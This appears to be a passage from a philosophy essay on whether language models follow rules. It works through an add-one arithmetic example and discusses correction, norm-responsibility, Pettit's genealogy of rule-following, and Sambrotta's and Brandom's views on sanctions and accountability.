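The user who writes the demonstrations and checks the answers supplies a sort of practice. Someone besides the model can now say that 11 is wrong, so there is a difference between being right and seeming right, as section 202 requires. But a person who corrects a clock also supplies this difference, so it shows only that the output can be assessed.

A correction in the conversation goes further, because the model can respond to it. Suppose the prompt contains only the first odd sum, "1 + 3 = 5". The model answers 11 to "8 + 3 =", and the user writes "No, 12". At the error rates of the earlier Bayesian example, the first sum gives the add-one rule a probability of about one half. A predictor that treated both answers as ordinary demonstrations would learn nothing from them, because the 11 would divide the odds in favour of the rule by 990 and the 12 would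 multiply them by the same amount. If the predictor discounted the 11, the probability would rise to 99.9%. A model therefore benefits from the correction only if it treats the user's answer as overruling its own.

That is a real response to correction, although a predictor could learn it from the many texts in which a better answer follows "no". The evidence would be stronger if the model also changed earlier answers with the same fault and rejected a mistaken correction such as "No, 13". Its apologies are weak evidence, because raters reward them.

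Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that disputes like this one conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. A system is *norm-sensitive* if it tracks norms and adjusts when it violates them. It is *norm-responsible* if it also recognizes that the norms bind it, accepts its commitments as its own and is accountable for them. Leighton holds that language models are norm-sensitive, and so really take part in linguistic practice, but are not at all norm-responsible.

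One piece of evidence for this is that a correction may not last beyond the conversation. A user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and the model apologizes and corrects itself, but in a new conversation it may say Sydney again. Leighton takes this to show that the model never really revised anything. That is a fair point about Canberra, which is the capital in every conversation, but not about the add-one rule, which applies only in conversations that contain the demonstrations. In a new conversation without them, the model should answer 11. For a rule that comes from a prompt, the relevant test is whether a correction lasts until the end of that conversation.

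Leighton argues that a model that reasons in writing or has a memory would still have to identify earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as binding, and take responsibility for resolving conflicts with it. Current models, on this account, treat it as more text that affects the next token. Leighton describes the gap as conceptual and beyond the reach of better training, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the analysis concerns only current designs. Training might produce the three conditions if they describe what a system does with its earlier answers. But Leighton elsewhere suggests that they require self-consciousness, in which case behaviour in a conversation may never show whether a model meets them.

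The evidence on withdrawal is limited. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, treated one of Claude's answers as a set of commitments in Brandom's sense, then introduced a finding that conflicted with one of the answer's premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not clearly withdraw anything. One answer from one model can't support a general conclusion, but the method would suit the prompt about sums, where it is much easier to specify what a withdrawal should change.

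If only the user makes corrections, the model is an object of assessment. The case changes somewhat if the model can correct the user. Suppose the user adds "9 + 4 = 13" to the original sums, the model points out that this doesn't fit, and the user sees the slip and changes 13 to 14. The user still decides which rule is in force, as anyone who sets a puzzle does, but not whether a given answer fits it. *Asymmetric Communication* would reply that the model's objection counted only because the user accepted it. But the same is true when a pupil spots a teacher's mistake. The model still differs from the pupil in accountability, since nobody would hold the model to its objection the next day.

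### Joint action and teaching

Pettit explains why correction in both directions should matter so much. In his genealogy, he imagines "humanoids", creatures like us who don't yet follow rules, and asks how they would come to follow them. He concentrates on basic rules, which nobody can follow by applying a definition.

They begin with sensitivity to patterns. A pigeon that learns to peck at triangular doors has this sensitivity. Its brain represents triangles, but it can't attend to triangularity itself or try to identify it correctly. Pettit describes this as a representation *in* the animal but not *for* it.

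Humanoids who plan to hunt a kind of animal together, say a "tigroo", must also think about the kind as well as individual animals, and must expect their partners to have the same kind in mind. But if two of them disagree about whether something is a tigroo, they may just give up on the hunt. Each could still be going by whatever seems to them to be a tigroo.

Teaching changes this, because teacher and learner assume that there is one pattern they are both trying to get right. When they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, perhaps because of a poor view or faulty eyesight. They look for the cause, often by asking what others think. They may defer to the majority, but they do so to find out what the animal is, not merely to agree. Each now knows that they can get the pattern wrong.

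The "+ 1" inside Gemma-2 corresponds to the first stage. It is a representation in the model, but the experiments don't show that it is a representation for the model. A rule that a model writes down and consults in later steps is a better candidate for that. Whether a model reaches the last stage depends mainly on how it treats disagreement. If it changes 12 to 13 because the user prefers 13, it is agreeing for the sake of agreement, but if it asks whether the user misread the 3 as a 4, it is at least doing what Pettit's humanoids do.

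Pettit accepts that an individual might come to follow rules without other people, by checking their own answers against one another, as in his 1990 account, but he thinks this is unlikely without teaching. His genealogy therefore gives a likely route to rule-following for creatures like us, but it doesn't show that a system built differently must take the same route.

### Sanctions, stakes and training

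Those who deny that models follow rules often say that a model has nothing to lose. Sambrotta (2023) develops this argument in *If God Looked Into AIs*, claiming that using language means following rules of inference, which one can learn only from people who hold one to account. Holding someone to account involves praise, blame, reward and punishment. Because machines can't appreciate any of these, Sambrotta concludes that nobody can hold them to account and that today's models are not language users, but allows that future systems might be.

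On this argument, sanctions must both change the learner's behaviour, so that it improves after mistakes, and matter to the learner. Training meets the first requirement by adjusting a model's weights whenever its output scores badly. Whether anything matters to a language model is uncertain, but it isn't obvious that following a rule depends on it. A pupil who doesn't care about marks has still made a mistake if she writes 13 for the add-one sum, and a court can fine a company even though the company feels nothing.

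Brandom's account doesn't require suffering either. He holds that the penalty for breaking a norm can be a loss of standing, such as losing the right to do something. A user who starts checking a model's sums before accepting them has withdrawn an entitlement. But the loss falls mostly on others, because the developer may lose a customer while the same model continues to answer thousands of other people as before. This is a better reason to deny that models are accountable than the absence of pain, and it depends as much on how companies run models as on what models are.

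A defender of models can reply that training on human text and feedback is training into a practice. The text is full of people correcting, challenging and justifying what others say, and the raters apply the standards of that practice. Sambrotta answers that feedback calibrates a model without initiating it into a practice, because raters don't treat the model as having committed itself. But parents correct a two-year-old long before she can be answerable for what she says. On Sellars's account, all training begins this way, with trainers acting on rules that the learner can't yet think about. So the absence of commitment during training doesn't show that training can't lead to it.

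The child and the model differ more clearly afterwards. She grows up to teach and correct others, who come to rely on her word and blame her when she is wrong. A model can already do some of the correcting, but people decide whether its corrections count and are responsible for the results. *Asymmetric Communication* leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in such a practice. For now, the reply doesn't establish rule-following in the full social sense. Training can explain how a model continues from two odd sums as people would, but training alone doesn't make anyone hold the model to the answer 12.
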